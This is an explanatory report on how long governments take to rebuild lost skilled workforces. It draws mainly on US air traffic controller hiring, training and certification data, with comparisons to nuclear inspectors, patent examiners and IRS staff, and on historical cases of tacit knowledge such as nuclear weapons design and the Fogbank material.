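# How long it takes to rebuild a skilled public workforce after it is lost

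## What counts as losing a skilled public workforce, and as rebuilding it?

A skilled public workforce is a group of government employees whose jobs take long training to do well, such as air traffic controllers, tax auditors, and the engineers who design a navy's nuclear submarines. A government may lose them by firing them after a strike, cutting their budget, not hiring for a few years, or purging them for their politics. Rebuilding the workforce usually takes far longer than losing it, because the agency has to recruit and screen new people, then find others who can already do the work to teach them.

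The subject has become pressing in the United States since 2025, when the federal government began to cut its staff quickly. It did so partly through deferred resignation programs, under which employees agreed to leave in return for some months of pay. Agencies replaced 20,600 of these employees, according to an analysis described in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026). The Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel office, responded that around 85 percent of the departures had led to no replacement. Neither number measures whether the replacements can do the work of those who left. *The biggest story in the federal workforce cuts isn't how many left* (Akram, 2026) argues that the cuts changed the expertise available to the government as well as the size of its workforce.

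Agencies are meanwhile giving work to AI. Nearly 200 AI agents were already running autonomously at the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US armed forces (Konkel, 2026, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*). An IT official at the Agriculture Department said it no longer had the staff to have a person check what its AI does (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Some units are hiring again. A Treasury service center, for example, is recruiting IT professionals after broad cuts while also pushing AI (Bracken, 2026, *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent*). If an AI system fails, or a government stops trusting it, people have to take the work back. Whether they can, and how soon, depends on what the agency lost and what counts as recovery.

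The loss and rebuilding of a skilled workforce are easiest to see in air traffic control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the US system, counts its people at every step of training, and each controller is certified on a specific date. Many civil service jobs have no certificate to show when a newcomer became skilled.

### Kinds of loss

A worker is fully proficient once they do the whole job unsupervised at the normal standard. Losses of such workers differ in speed, in extent, and in whether there remains an experienced core of fully proficient workers who can train others.

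The air traffic control workforce suffered a sudden, partial loss in August 1981, when President Reagan fired the striking controllers. More than half of the workforce was gone within days, but 4,669 working controllers remained, according to *Recovery of the FAA Air Traffic Control Specialist Workforce, 1981-1992* (Broach, 1998).

The FAA's more recent loss was slow and involved no firings. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 14,007 controllers at the end of fiscal year 2015 and 13,164 ten years later, about 6 percent fewer. Flights rose by about 10 percent between 2015 and 2024. According to GAO's *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025), automatic budget cuts in 2013 led to a hiring freeze, and over three years the FAA hired about 1,200 fewer controllers than it had planned. A 35-day government shutdown in the winter of 2018–19 then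 stopped all hiring and training, and in 2020 the pandemic closed the training academy for four months.

A hiring pause shrinks a workforce through attrition, the share of staff who leave in a year for any reason. In *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, the FAA forecasts that 760 of 10,693 certified controllers, about 7 percent, will retire, resign or move to other posts in fiscal 2026. An agency that hired nobody for a year would lose roughly that share of its skilled staff. The gap would open some years later, when the missing recruits would have finished training, because people already in training would continue to qualify until then.

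Total loss means that nobody remains who can do the work or teach it. It can also happen slowly. If an agency handed a task to AI and did not replace its specialists as they retired, it would lose them at the ordinary rate of attrition, and no single departure would seem decisive.

National totals don't show whether each facility has enough controllers. In September 2025 the control towers at Teterboro, New Jersey, and Akron-Canton, Ohio, each had 19 controllers, including trainees, but the FAA's staffing target was 28 for Teterboro and 15 for Akron-Canton. Moving controllers between facilities takes time because a certification covers only one facility's airspace. In April 2026 about 1,000 previously certified controllers were back in training because they had relocated.

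A surviving core of workers matters so much because part of any skill is tacit knowledge, which people pass on through practice. Nobody has written this knowledge down, and perhaps nobody can. The rest is explicit knowledge, which people can store and pass on in words, formulas, drawings or files.

### The stages of rebuilding

Most skilled trades rebuild in much the same order, starting with recruiting, though they may use different names for the steps. The FAA receives an average of about 18,500 applications each time it opens air traffic controller jobs to people without experience.

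Screening then removes most applicants. The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, reports that 12,859 people without controller experience applied in fiscal 2024. Of these, 8,625 met the basic requirements, 5,329 took the aptitude test, and 2,184 scored high enough for a provisional offer. Medical and security checks typically rule out about half of the people who receive one. Lack of ability doesn't explain all of these losses, because more than a third of the applicants whom the FAA invited to the test never took it, and some of them would presumably have passed.

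Classroom training at the FAA's academy begins with a 19-day course on the fundamentals, followed by 37 to 66 days of lessons and simulation for one type of facility. Nearly all the instructors are former controllers, so even this stage relies on people who already have the skills.

On-the-job training means doing live work under a qualified colleague. At the assigned facility, the recruit does more classroom and simulator exercises and then directs real aircraft while an experienced controller supervises. Retired controllers can help with the exercises, but the National Academies note that they cannot supervise live traffic because they are not current in that facility's practice. Only the experienced core can do that. A trainee who has qualified on a few positions can work them alone, which eases a staff shortage, but a manager who relies on this too often delays the trainee's progress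 on the remaining positions.

Certification is the last step. A certified controller has qualified on every position in an assigned area (the FAA's term was "full performance level" in the 1980s and is "certified professional controller" now). The time to proficiency is the time from hiring to certification. FAA officials told GAO that it takes two to six years to get from application to certification. Of the inexperienced applicants from fiscal 2017 to 2022 who started at the academy, about 43 percent were neither controllers nor trainees by 2024. The pass rate, meaning the share of trainees who reach full proficiency, can therefore be at most about 57 percent for that group, and it will be lower if any of those still in training drop out.

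Controllers continue to gain experience for years after certification. Recruits on the airport side usually start at simpler facilities and have to certify again if they later move to a busier one. Supervisors are also drawn from the controller ranks, with 212 promotions expected in fiscal 2026. A workforce made up entirely of newly certified controllers would meet the formal standard for proficiency but lack the people who normally run a shift.

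An agency can skip some stages by bringing back former workers (recall), although people lose proficiency when they stop practising (skill decay). It can also hire people who learned the trade elsewhere. The FAA, for example, sends experienced controllers, mostly from the military, straight to on-the-job training. GAO found that their share of new trainees fell from 37 percent in fiscal 2019 to 20 percent in 2023.

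### Four finishing lines

"Recovered" can mean at least four things, and they give different dates for the same workforce:

- Headcount: the agency employs as many people as before the loss, or as many as its target requires.
- Full proficiency: enough of those people can do the whole job unsupervised.
- Output and safety: the service handles the old volume of work with the old margin against error.
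- Spread of experience: ages and lengths of service are mixed again, so that people retire a few at a time.

Headcount tends to recover before the number of certified staff does, because trainees count from the day they are hired. In September 2025 the FAA had 14,832 controllers and trainees, 18 percent more than the target of 12,563 that it set the following spring. Only 10,693 were certified, 15 percent below that target. The FAA hired 2,235 trainees in fiscal 2026, the most in its history, but as of August it was still about 1,500 certified controllers short, as Daleo reported in *FAA Breaks ATC Hiring Record, But More Work Remains* (2026).

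Output can also recover long before proficiency does. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1989) gives figures for 1988, seven years after the firings. Flight operations had passed 80 million a year, up from 60 million in fiscal 1982 (probably a low base, since it was the first full year after the strike). Yet the FAA had 14,437 controllers, down from 16,244, and about 3,300 fewer fully proficient ones than before.

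Much of the strain fell on the people who remained. In the same survey, 65 percent of controllers said they typically handled too much traffic at peak times, and 59 percent said they worked too long without a break. Only 5 percent of their facility managers thought controllers handled too much traffic. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent body that assessed the answers for GAO, judged the system "not unsafe" but its margin of safety "less than desirable" and essentially unchanged since 1985. This is expert opinion about a survey, and GAO thought a realistic quantitative assessment of safety was impossible, so the safety half of the line is the hardest to put a date on.

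Overtime is a rougher measure of the same strain, but it is easier to count. It rose from 1.7 percent of controllers' time in 2013 to 7.3 percent in 2025, and its annual cost rose from $53 million to $259 million. A service that relies on overtime to maintain its volume has not recovered enough to withstand a bad year.

A spread of experience takes longest to rebuild. An agency that replaces thousands of people within a few years ends up with a workforce of nearly the same age. In April 1996, some 63 percent of US controllers were in their thirties. Ten years later that group had reached its forties, and the FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2025* (2025) shows almost 1,900 controllers aged 46 or 47 in September 2006. Retirements among the replacements hired in the early 1980s peaked in 2007, 26 years after the firings.

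Sources can apply the same standard for recovery and reach opposite conclusions. Broach calls the recovery complete by mid-1992 and describes a workforce of about 14,400 in 1995 as "near its pre-strike level". GAO had found almost exactly that number in 1988 and reported it as 1,800 too few. The two may have counted different categories of staff, which is a common problem. For September 2025, for example, GAO's and the FAA's counts of controllers working or training at facilities differ by about a thousand.

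### A target can move

In May 2026 the FAA cut its goal for certified controllers by 14 percent, from 14,633 to 12,563. The older figure came from a model the agency developed in 2023 with the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association. AVweb's *FAA Lowers Controller Staffing Target* reports that the union had no part in the new plan.

Most of the change seems to come from the FAA's assumption about how many controllers it must employ for each one it wants at work. It needs more than one because controllers spend part of their paid time on leave, in training and on other duties. The FAA lowered this multiplier, its "availability factor", from 2.14 to 1.87. With everything else equal, that would reduce the old target from 14,633 to about 12,790. The comparison with the new target is rough because the two targets rest on different models.

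Tuquero (2026), in *Did Trump's FAA slash the staffing target for air traffic control?*, explains the dispute over two staffing models. The FAA's own model uses traffic data and calculations for each facility. The joint model started from the hours controllers must cover on a typical busy day and drew on surveys of local managers. The National Academies committee preferred the FAA's model, partly because the joint one could not forecast needs from projected traffic. The union had called the FAA's approach "the root cause of the staffing crisis we now face".

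The lower number has a basis, but the plan for reaching it is optimistic. The FAA expects that better scheduling software could raise the time a controller spends directing traffic from about four hours in an eight-hour shift to more than five, which it estimates would close the remaining gap. The average time spent directing traffic has not exceeded 4.68 hours in any year since 2008.

Changing the staffing target has a large effect on when a workforce counts as rebuilt. The FAA (2026) reported about 11,000 certified controllers in April, which was about 3,600 short of the old target and 1,600 short of the new one. Lowering the target cut the shortfall by 2,000 without training anyone. An estimate of rebuilding time therefore has to name its target and keep to it. The simplest rule is to use the number from before the loss, though traffic and equipment change over a decade and that number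 may no longer be right. The amount of training still needed is much the same under either target. Michael McCormick, a professor of air traffic management who helped develop the joint model, told Tuquero that the FAA needs to hire more than 2,000 controllers a year for at least three years whichever model it uses.

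## How long does one recruit take to become fully proficient?

A US air traffic controller takes about three years on average to certify after starting training, and more than four at the facilities that handle high-altitude traffic. For other skilled public jobs, most published figures range from one to three years. These figures are not fully comparable because agencies start counting at different points and use different standards of proficiency. Air traffic control is the best job to examine in detail because the National Academies committee could use the FAA's records of every controller since fiscal 2010.

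### One controller, from application to certification

The committee compared the 1,811 people the FAA hired in fiscal 2024 with about 14,200 applicants, which gives a hiring rate of about 13 percent. The true rate was probably nearer 11 percent, because the FAA reported more than 16,450 applicants that year. The committee's total appears to use the previous year's count of experienced applicants.

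Most successful applicants start an academy class six to ten months after applying. Medical clearance is often the slowest part. GAO found that it took four to eight months on average between 2017 and 2022, although many candidates who needed no extra psychological evaluation finished in a month or two. In recent years, candidates who needed the extra evaluation have waited more than two years on average.

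New recruits then spend three to five months at the academy. The FAA randomly assigns them to a track for either "terminal" facilities (airport towers and the radar rooms that guide aircraft near airports) or en route centers, which mainly guide aircraft at cruising altitude. The FAA grades facilities by complexity from level 4 to level 12. Every center is at level 10 or above, while nearly three-quarters of the academy's terminal graduates first certify at facilities graded 4 to 7.

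Training at the facility is the longest stage. The FAA's goal was for all training to take 1.5 years at terminals at levels 4 to 6, 2 years at levels 7 to 9, 2.5 years at the busiest terminals and 3 years at the centers. In fiscal 2019, the last year with nearly complete data, recruits took an average of 1.6 to 1.9 years at levels 4 to 6, close to the goal, and 4.3 years at the centers, up from 3.1 in fiscal 2010.

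The pandemic probably explains part of that rise. On-the-job training stopped or slowed at many facilities in 2020, when people who had started in 2019 would have been partway through. In fiscal 2015, the average for facilities at levels 10 to 12 was still about three years. The committee did not settle on a cause and urged the FAA to find one.

Many recruits never certify. The committee expected 65 to 75 percent of hires to succeed, or about 1,250 of 1,800, but it also reported an FAA estimate of about 900, or half. The record fits the lower estimate better. The pass rate fell from 81 percent in fiscal 2010 to as low as 51 percent in fiscal 2017, when 41 percent of hires failed at the academy. In fiscal 2019 it was 61 percent, with another 7 percent still in training. These averages include experienced controllers, who do much better. Among academy graduates alone, the committee puts the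 2019 rate at 46 percent for centers and 55 percent for terminals.

The FAA's forecasts also suggest a low pass rate. In its 2025 plan, the FAA expected to hire 8,900 people over four years and, in the same period, to lose 4,010 who would fail at the academy or at their first facility, equal to 45 percent of the number hired. The comparison is approximate, since some of those failures are people hired earlier and some of the new hires will fail later. Still, a planner who assumed a 70 percent pass rate when it was really 55 percent would end up with about a fifth fewer controllers than expected.

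Controllers who moved from a small terminal to a busier one took 1.4 years to certify at the first, worked there for another 1.9 years, and then took 1.6 years to certify at the second. The whole route took about five years from the start of training, although they were doing useful work for much of that time. Only 1,166 people completed it in 15 years, about 78 a year, while terminals lose roughly 400 controllers a year to retirement, resignation, removal and death.

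### Where the clock starts and stops

In May 2026, the FAA said that certifying a new controller "can take more than two years." The National Academies' chapter on training gives an average of more than 5 to 5.5 years. The figures differ mostly because they cover different things.

| Time | Clock starts | Clock stops | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 years | Hiring | Certification, depending on the facility | FAA |
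| 2.9 years | Start of training | First certification, average for all facilities | National Academies |
| 4.3 years | Start of training | First certification at a center | National Academies |
| At least 4.8 years | Tentative job offer | First certification at a center | National Academies |
| 5.5 to 6.5 years | Tentative job offer | Second certification, at a busier terminal | National Academies |
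| 2 to 6 years | Application | Certification, any facility | GAO |

The FAA's figure of "more than two years" leaves out the months of medical and security checks that follow a tentative offer. It is also closer to a minimum than an average, because it would still be correct for a recruit who took five years.

The committee's opening figure of five years or more is too high for a typical recruit. The committee corrected its table of certification times after publication, and only the longest routes in the corrected table take that long. A typical recruit who succeeds takes about three and a half to four years, which is the 2.9-year average plus the usual 6 to 12 months between tentative offer and training.

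### Other skilled jobs

The technicians who maintain the FAA's radar, radios and navigation equipment have a certification much like the controllers'. According to the FAA workforce plan for these technicians, certification takes two years on average. But the plan later says that two years is about enough to train on at least one system, and that certification on several systems, which the full grade requires, takes "even longer".

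The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US reactors, usually ends its training with an oral examination. According to the NRC, inspectors stationed at a plant face a board of at least three members, who judge how well a candidate would handle situations likely to come up on the job. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025) cites a 2021 finding that few people were qualified to inspect whether plants can account for their nuclear material. Earning this qualification could take more than two years, and the agency had no plan for qualifying more people quickly. One NRC regional office runs a two-year program for entry-level inspectors, but they may qualify before it ends, so the program's length does not show how long they take to become proficient.

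Reactor operators mostly work for power companies, but they need a federal license. *Innovative Approach to the Nuclear Initial License Operator Training*, from the industry's trade association, NEI, describes how Duke Energy redesigned its license course to take 12 months. The old course took 15 to 24 months at the company's six nuclear stations.

A patent examiner becomes fully independent when they are authorized to sign decisions without a senior colleague's approval. The last stage before that takes about 18 months, according to the US patent office. During this stage, reviewers closely check at least 34 of the examiner's official letters to applicants. The total time from hiring is longer because new examiners have to work up to this stage.

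The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has no equivalent test for the staff who sort out identity theft, large refunds and other complicated accounts. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the IRS, says they need three years or more of training and experience, if experienced managers have time to support them.

Time to proficiency is harder to estimate for revenue agents, who audit financial records, because they can be proficient in one kind of audit and new to another. TIGTA (2023), the inspector general for tax administration, found that the IRS treated training in high-income audits as specialized and gave it only to those who needed it for their current work. A single estimate would therefore mean little unless it specified the type of return.

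| Job | What counts as proficient | Published time | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller, terminal at levels 4 to 6 | Certified on every position | 1.6 to 1.9 years from start of training | National Academies, from individual records |
| Controller, en route center | Certified on every position in an area | 4.3 years from start of training | National Academies, from individual records |
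| Aviation systems technician | Certified on several systems | 2 years on average, or longer | FAA |
| Nuclear material inspector | Qualified, usually by oral board | Can exceed 2 years | NRC Office of the Inspector General |
| Entry-level nuclear inspector | Qualified as an inspector | 2-year program; some qualify sooner | NRC |
| Reactor operator | Holds a federal license | 12 months of license training, formerly 15 to 24 | Duke Energy, through NEI |
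| Patent examiner | Signs decisions alone | About 18 months for the last stage | USPTO |
| Tax service staff, complex accounts | Can resolve them well (no formal test) | At least 3 years | Taxpayer Advocate Service |

Only the controller figures are averages that outsiders calculated from individual careers. The others are program lengths, official estimates or informed judgments. A table like this also favors jobs whose training ends in a test, because the test date can be used to mark proficiency. Training time is harder to measure in work such as diplomacy or intelligence analysis, where opinions largely determine when a newcomer counts as fully proficient.

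### What makes a job slow to learn

Local knowledge is the easiest cause to measure. Controllers who transfer already know how to direct aircraft, but they take about a year and a half on average to certify at the new facility, and some fail. They spend part of that time learning the new airspace and part adjusting to busier traffic, since nearly half of transfers are to a higher-level facility. Prior experience still helps a great deal. About 80 percent of experienced hires who started at the busier terminals certified, taking roughly two and a half years.

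FAA technicians take a long time to become fully proficient because they have to learn many different systems. The FAA has about 74,000 pieces of equipment, some designed in the 1960s, and divides the work into five disciplines. A technician at a small site may need certifications in several of them. Each system requires another course and more practice, so a technician can be useful long before reaching the full grade.

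In patent work, much of the delay comes from waiting for cases to advance. Examiners learn about amendments, final rejections and appeals in separate courses because these occur late in the life of an application. A new examiner can take the course on appeals at any time but can't practice on one until a case reaches that stage. Tax audits and litigation have the same difficulty. More teaching does little to speed up this part of the training, though an agency could give trainees cases that are already well advanced.

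In any job that deals with rare emergencies, a trainee may spend a year on live work without facing the failure or storm that would show whether they can cope. Oral boards and simulators partly make up for this by testing trainees on hypothetical or simulated emergencies. They let an agency certify someone sooner than live experience alone would allow, but that person may still be working alone when they first face a real emergency.

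Legal certification can lengthen or shorten training. It adds an examination and stops a short-staffed manager from declaring a trainee ready. But an outside test also allows an agency or company to shorten its course, as Duke did, because the results would show if the course no longer prepared people properly. The NRC (2025) has a competency-based route on which resident inspectors take very few compulsory courses and qualify by showing that they can perform each critical task. NRC managers can also recommend experienced reactor staff for qualification after a review of their knowledge, without further training. In that case the time to proficiency is close to zero, because the person learned the job elsewhere.

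Waiting for security clearance adds time without teaching recruits anything, but it does not always have to delay training. The FAA can give most applicants a waiver that lets them start before the full background investigation is complete.

### Learning and waiting

A center controller spends 4.8 years getting from tentative offer to certification, with roughly six months of checks and waiting, four months of academy classes, and four years at the facility. The time at the facility combines learning and waiting, and most of the uncertainty is in that period.

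Trainees can be waiting for further training even while they work, because a short-staffed facility may keep them on the positions they already know. FAA officials also told GAO that shortages of instructors and simulators make training take longer. The size of this delay is uncertain, but training time at the centers rose by more than a year between fiscal 2010 and 2019. Most of that increase was probably delay, unless the job became much harder.

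Administrative waiting is easier to cut. The FAA announced in July 2025 that it had cut more than five months from the process before the academy, but in the workforce plan it published in 2026, it reported a saving of more than four months, and only "in some cases". Even five months is less than a tenth of the time from tentative offer to certification at a center. It would be a much larger share for a recruit going to a small tower, where training takes less than two years.

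Shorter waits also help keep recruits. In WBHM's *Inside a school that's working to fix the U.S. shortage of air traffic controllers*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy says that applicants could wait over a year for an academy seat and that many young people chose another career. In GAO's data, about 14 percent of inexperienced applicants who had passed every check and received a final offer turned it down, and officials thought the length of the process was one reason. The FAA says that a lapse in federal funding at the start of fiscal 2026 also led some candidates to decline jobs and some trainees to leave, even though the academy stayed open.

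Hiring accounts for a smaller share of the total time in tax work. The IRS took an average of 93 days to hire someone in fiscal 2024, up from 85 the year before, according to Federal News Network's *IRS workforce surpasses 100,000 employees, but faces 'war of attrition' retaining staff* (2025). Because proficiency then takes three years of training and experience, halving the hiring time would produce a proficient employee only about six and a half weeks sooner.

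### How far to trust the figures

An agency has reason to give a long training time when it wants to protect its budget and a short one when it is promising a quick recovery. The FAA's recent statements lean toward the short one. It gave the "more than two years" figure when announcing a plan to "erase" the controller shortage. In the plan, the FAA says new hires can progress in two to three years if facilities have enough controllers each day to leave time for training. Many facilities are short of controllers, so the FAA is partly assuming the recovery that its estimate is meant to predict. The agency is also harder to check now because, as GAO noted, the 2025 plan omits the goal it used to publish for the length of on-the-job training.

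The Taxpayer Advocate Service has the opposite incentive, since it exists to press the IRS for better service and was arguing for better hiring and training. Its three-year figure is a judgment by people who know the work and is not backed by published data on individual employees. It could be too high for someone who handles one type of problem, or too low for an office that has lost its experienced managers, since the estimate assumes those managers are still there.

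Duke's 12-month figure comes from an industry that tends to advertise efficient training, but the company doesn't set its own pass mark. It designed the course for a 100 percent pass rate on the NRC's exam. If training times were inflated everywhere, we would expect to see more cuts like this one, so it is some evidence that other agencies' courses could be shorter too. It is unclear how much time similar changes would save in work learned mostly on live traffic or real cases.

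The National Academies' averages are the most reliable of these figures, but they include only people who certified. They leave out anyone still in training after several years, so the averages for recent groups are slightly too low.

Elsewhere, the records may be too poor to calculate an average. When the NRC Office of the Inspector General checked 148 employees whose positions required particular qualifications, it found records for only 85 in the agency's two main systems. Managers produced proof for another 15 and had none for 7. The remaining 41, more than a quarter of the sample, were still in training for their required qualification.

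## Why can the lost skill not be recovered from documents alone?

Documents record only the explicit part of a skill. After an agency loses its experienced workers, new staff can learn a good deal from its manuals, course notes and old case files, but they have to work out the rest by trial and error. This usually takes longer than learning from someone who has the skill, and they may end up with a somewhat different skill.

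Most of the evidence comes from laboratories and weapons programs. It is easier to tell there than in an office whether people have recovered a skill, because what they are trying to build either works or doesn't.

### Polanyi's idea and Collins's lasers

The sociologist Harry Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge. Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. A physicist can state the rule for how a cyclist must steer to stay upright, for example, but a child who memorized it would still fall off. Polanyi also described a medical student who at first sees only shadows in a chest X-ray, and who learns to pick out signs of disease by looking at many X-rays while an expert comments on them.

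In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) compared laboratories that were building copies of the same laser. None of them got it working from written accounts alone. The groups that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one. Contact with a go-between who only knew about the laser was not enough.

The people copying the published device were trained physicists, so a lack of general ability doesn't explain their failures. Collins had not heard of tacit knowledge when he wrote the paper and added the term after a referee suggested it, so he wasn't trying to confirm Polanyi's theory. However, the sample was small, and competing laboratories sometimes withheld details they could have written down.

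Even experts can take a long time to repeat each other's work. Russian scientists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly its vibrations die away, about 20 years before anyone in the West could repeat the measurement in 1999. Collins attributes at least some of that delay to missing tacit knowledge.

Collins later divided tacit knowledge according to why it stays unwritten. People could write some of it down but don't, because they want to keep it secret or don't realize that a newcomer lacks it. Some is physical, like balancing on a bicycle. The rest belongs to a community rather than to any one member, and people acquire it by taking part (Taber, 2013, in a review of Collins's book on the subject). An agency facing a wave of retirements can use careful interviews to capture what its staff never thought to write down, but interviews will do much less for physical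 skills or for knowledge that a whole office shares.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

In a 1995 article, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented if designing them requires tacit as well as explicit knowledge. If the designers died without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent the weapons even with the old documents in hand. The usual view that the knowledge of how to make the bomb will always exist holds only if explicit knowledge is enough. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that a break of about two generations might be long enough for the skill to be lost. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*.

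By 1943 physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the first atomic bombs, understood the basic science well, and some thought the design work would be simple. Robert Oppenheimer, who was to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, guessed in 1942 that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later its technical staff numbered about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

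This history shows that textbook physics was not enough, but the missing knowledge may not have been tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that the physicists might only have needed explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy.

Their second body of evidence, interviews with nearly 50 current and retired staff of the US weapons laboratories, bears more directly on tacit knowledge. By then the laboratories had computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a design would behave, but designers said that these were approximations and that it took experience to know when to trust them. A new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, mostly by working alongside senior designers. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and given up. One interviewee estimated that the country had only about 50 good designers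 in the late 1980s.

The interviewees also said that some senior laboratory staff left during a three-year pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958. Their younger colleagues came to trust the computer predictions more, even though they had less to check their judgment against. After testing resumed, one test showed that the predictions had badly underestimated the effects of aging on the weapons.

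Some of this testimony came from opponents of a nuclear test ban, who had an interest in saying that computers could not replace experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi answered that designers who supported a ban did not deny the role of judgment, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had the most reason to promote their programs.

The third body of evidence is the record of countries that later built a bomb, some with detailed information about the American design.

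| Program | Start | First test | Known design help from an earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed diagram and description, but no people |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Former Los Alamos staff and a manual they wrote from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Some Soviet data, but no experienced designers |

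Both the Soviet Union and Britain set out to copy the American bomb, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given the Soviets a description of the bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, later said his team still "had to do all the same calculations and experiments." The British team knew what the finished parts should be like but often didn't know how to make them. Early plans for Britain's whole atomic research establishment, including its reactor work, had assumed fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the program had more than 5,000, with over 1,000 working on weapons.

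The time each country took to build an atomic bomb is poor evidence for tacit knowledge. Britain had people as well as documents and still took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had only documents. France apparently had neither and took as long as Britain. Money, political priority and the time needed to produce the nuclear material affected all these figures, and MacKenzie and Spinardi warned against using them to calculate how long design takes. Secrecy may also explain some of the repeated Soviet work, since only Khariton and a few trusted colleagues saw Fuchs's documents.

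The difficulties that the copying teams reported are more persuasive, and they recurred decades later in Pakistan. US officials said that China had given Pakistan a complete, tested design. One official remarked that a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try," and the Pakistanis reportedly needed several years to master part of the design.

Some evidence counts against this argument. Every country's first nuclear test seems to have succeeded, which is surprising if the necessary skill is so hard to acquire without contact with people who have it. Most countries that later built the more powerful hydrogen bomb also made that step faster than the United States had. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that tacit knowledge might matter less there. They also noted that their interviewees had mostly worked on sophisticated weapons, which leave less room for error than simple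 ones. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper version of the argument, says that nothing in their research ruled out someone assembling a crude device reasonably quickly by taking shortcuts.

Documents shortened later teams' search for an approach that worked, but the teams still had to do most of the practice themselves. The evidence therefore supports a more modest claim than the word "uninvention" suggests.

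### Fogbank

In the 2000s, the United States had to relearn how to make a material code-named Fogbank, which is used in the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US warheads, needed more of it to extend the W76's life. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the agency had kept few records of the process when it last made the material in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew how to make it had since retired or left. The production facilities had closed in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant remained.

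NNSA recognized the danger when the program began in 2000. It planned to build a new plant by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile, it would practice in the pilot plant and look for a substitute material. It soon dropped the substitute, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, having done so before. In its review of an earlier warhead program, the agency had warned against that assumption.

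The pilot plant lost its funding after 2003 but received some again in 2004, when staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected product quality. The new plant opened about a year late. The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General warned in *W76 Life Extension Project* (May 2006) that the first refurbished warhead might be late and over budget.

In March 2007 NNSA found problems with its final batches of Fogbank. It made the material a priority across its laboratories and factories, an effort it called "Code Blue," but could not solve the problem in time. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

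The overrun came to $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million on the production problems, $23 million on developing a substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant on standby. Part of the standby money went to maintaining the skills of the technicians waiting to assemble the warheads, so that those skills would not be lost too.

Commentators disagreed about the cause. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported that the delay seemed to confirm fears that retiring engineers would take their knowledge with them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation responded that GAO had found bad management, not a lack of expertise. GAO does blame management for the overrun, but it also says NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank.

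The two explanations are compatible. The plant and the warhead were each about a year late, so better management might have prevented the delay, but NNSA would still have needed the two years to relearn something it had done in the 1980s. Production had stopped for less than 20 years, far short of two generations. Britain had similar trouble when it returned to designing nuclear submarines after a long gap.

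Fogbank is weaker evidence on whether documents are enough, because NNSA was short of documents as well as people. Better records might have saved much of the work. It also illustrates how records and experienced staff tend to disappear together, since an agency has little reason to write down what everybody there knows.

### How much easier is it the second time?

People recovering a skill know that the task is possible, which the original inventors did not. MacKenzie and Spinardi considered this an important limit on their argument. Several governments doubted that an atomic bomb was worth the enormous cost until the Americans succeeded in 1945. That success also showed later teams which approaches worked, so they could concentrate on one. A public agency likewise knows that its task is possible, because nobody doubts that people can control air traffic or audit a tax return. But knowing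 this helps the agency justify the effort more than it shortens the training.

Related trades can supply some of the missing skill. Someone who has worked in civilian nuclear power knows how to handle some of the same materials, and a bank investigator would bring useful habits to a tax agency. Recovery should be faster for work that has a close private equivalent. US air traffic control has few outside sources of skilled staff apart from the military.

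Machines can also replace skill. During the Manhattan Project, a group of women spent weeks using hand-operated machines to do calculations that a computer would later do automatically. Something similar happened with Fogbank over a much shorter period. In 2000, computer models could not establish whether a substitute would perform like the original, but by 2007 they had improved enough for NNSA to begin developing one. A good enough substitute makes the lost skill unnecessary. AI may replace more skill if it can hold and teach tacit knowledge.

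Equipment and documents cannot always make up for missing skill. Iraq's nuclear program had plenty of money and acquired specialized machines, computer programs and a large technical literature from abroad. By 1991, after some 15 years, it had still not produced a weapon, and its main weakness, according to one assessment, was a lack of skilled personnel. But Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, so missing skill was not the only cause.

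The sociologist Benjamin Sims argues that much of the tacit knowledge lies in the working relations between groups. On this view, an organization could keep many of its experts and still lose the ability to do the job, because they no longer know whom to consult or whose judgment to rely on. The weapons laboratories fit this account, since senior colleagues reviewed every design before it went into production. Fogbank also fits in part. The new plant was the first manufacturing facility built at its site in 30 years, and NNSA and its contractor disagreed over which safety rules applied and how to interpret them. People who had built such plants together before would probably have settled this sooner. If Sims is right, rehiring experts individually will restore less of the lost skill than one would expect from how many return.

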